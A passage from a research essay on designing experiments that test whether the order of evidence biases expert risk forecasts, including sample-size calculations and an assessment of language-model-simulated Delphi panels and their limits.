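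Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per order, or 126 in total. The table shows the size of difference that existing panels could have detected if their organisers had split them in two.

| Panel | People | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab forecasters, second survey | 65 | 0.70 |
| Wet-lab forecasters, first survey | 77 | 0.64 |
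| Two orders of 63 | 126 | 0.50 |
| Delphi survey of AI risks, finishers | 214 | 0.38 |
| Delphi survey of AI risks, everyone | 272 | 0.34 |

The test could reasonably aim to detect an order effect of half a standard deviation. The effect among the German auditors was about 0.6 standard deviations, and *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an effect of 0.52 from the position of an anchor, in research with 464 people. If a test with 63 people per order showed no effect, the margin of error would be about ±0.35 standard deviations, so a modest effect would still be possible.

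The probability of a catastrophe would be a poor main outcome. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts of a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If such forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the experiment, with 126 people, could reliably detect an order effect only if one order produced estimates about seven times as high as the other, a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a doubling would take about 500 people per order. If everyone also gave an estimate before reading either report, and these initial estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the final ones, the researchers could adjust for them and would need only about 180 per order. But committing to a number first might itself weaken the order effect.

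Researchers testing the order could recruit good general forecasters alongside biosecurity experts, as long as they randomised each group separately in case order affects them differently. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, compared forecasts with results for 100 research projects and found that expertise in a field didn't make people more accurate and that more confident forecasters were less accurate.

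A second experiment could settle the dispute about early estimates. Before everyone reads the same test results, one group would give an overall estimate, another would make conditional forecasts, and a third would write nothing. With 63 people in each group, the experiment would need 189 people, fewer than Saeri and colleagues recruited for their survey.

Experiments that include discussion need more participants, because people who talk to each other no longer give independent estimates. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.2 between members' final estimates, the researchers would need 19 groups per order, or 304 people in total. Testing private reading first would therefore be sensible.

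Neither experiment would capture path dependence, since the researchers supply all the evidence. Measuring it would require running whole assessments in different orders, and 126 uplift trials at $1.9 million each would cost about $240 million. In a cheaper version, researchers could plant known flaws in a small model and have dozens of red teams search for them for a day, some with an expert's list of threats and some without. Comparing the planted flaws that each group found would show which ones the list helped teams find and which it led them to miss.

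### Simulated panels

Recruiting 126 experts is slow, and *Scalable Delphi* describes a way to simulate experts with a language model instead. The model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another copy of it writes the anonymous summary between rounds. A human Delphi survey with three rounds typically takes three to four months. All the reported experiments with the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, cost about $530 in total.

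The true values of the risks that such panels estimate are unknown, so the researchers validated the method indirectly. They hid one result at a time from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to predict it from the rest. For the two main models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores and an average error of about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But this test used only the first round of estimates, so it didn't show whether the simulated exchange of views helps.

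The researchers also repeated three studies of human experts. In the pilot using Cybench tasks, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse for distant forecasts. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, the simulated medians were about half the human median.

In the simulated discussion, four of the five Opus experts misread an ambiguous question about ransom payments. The fifth read it correctly and answered $575,000, but lowered its answer to $275,000 after seeing that the others were far lower. Across the ransomware study, first-round answers from different personas on the same model were only 2.4 points apart on average, and this fell to 0.5 after the summary. Because the personas' answers differed so little, simulating 126 experts this way would be more like asking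 one expert repeatedly than surveying 126 different ones.

Running such panels in every order would cost very little. The Cybench study's five tasks can be arranged in 120 orders, and repeating the study with GPT-5.1 cost $1.69, so running all 120 would cost about $200. The results would probably show order effects, because language models have many order effects of their own. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they judged the strength of the evidence before or after stating their beliefs.

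But those effects wouldn't tell us much about human experts. *Bias by Necessity* traces order effects in language models to a design that processes each word using only the words before it. Its human experiments suggest that people have similar biases, but the size could easily differ. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not reliably reproduce their size. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found a more basic problem in a pilot with one small model, which gave nearly certain answers to 17 of 18 pairs of questions. A model that is always certain can't reproduce the shift of a few percentage points that a new order can cause in a group of people, because its answers either stay the same or switch completely.

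Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, a simulated order effect would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not change our view of whether human experts show that effect.

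Simulated panels are more useful for preparing the human experiment. They could reveal ambiguous questions, as they did with the ransom payments, before 126 experts have to answer them. Hullman and colleagues also describe a way to combine a human sample with a larger simulated one, using the people's answers to correct the model's errors. This could reduce the number of experts needed, though by how much depends on how well the model predicts their answers.

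If a developer uses an AI panel for the assessment itself, the panel's order effects matter in their own right. Unlike a human panel, an AI panel can start afresh with each order of the evidence, and the developer can average its answers. Covering every order takes 120 runs for five reports but more than 3.6 million for ten, so with ten the developer would have to use a random sample of orders.
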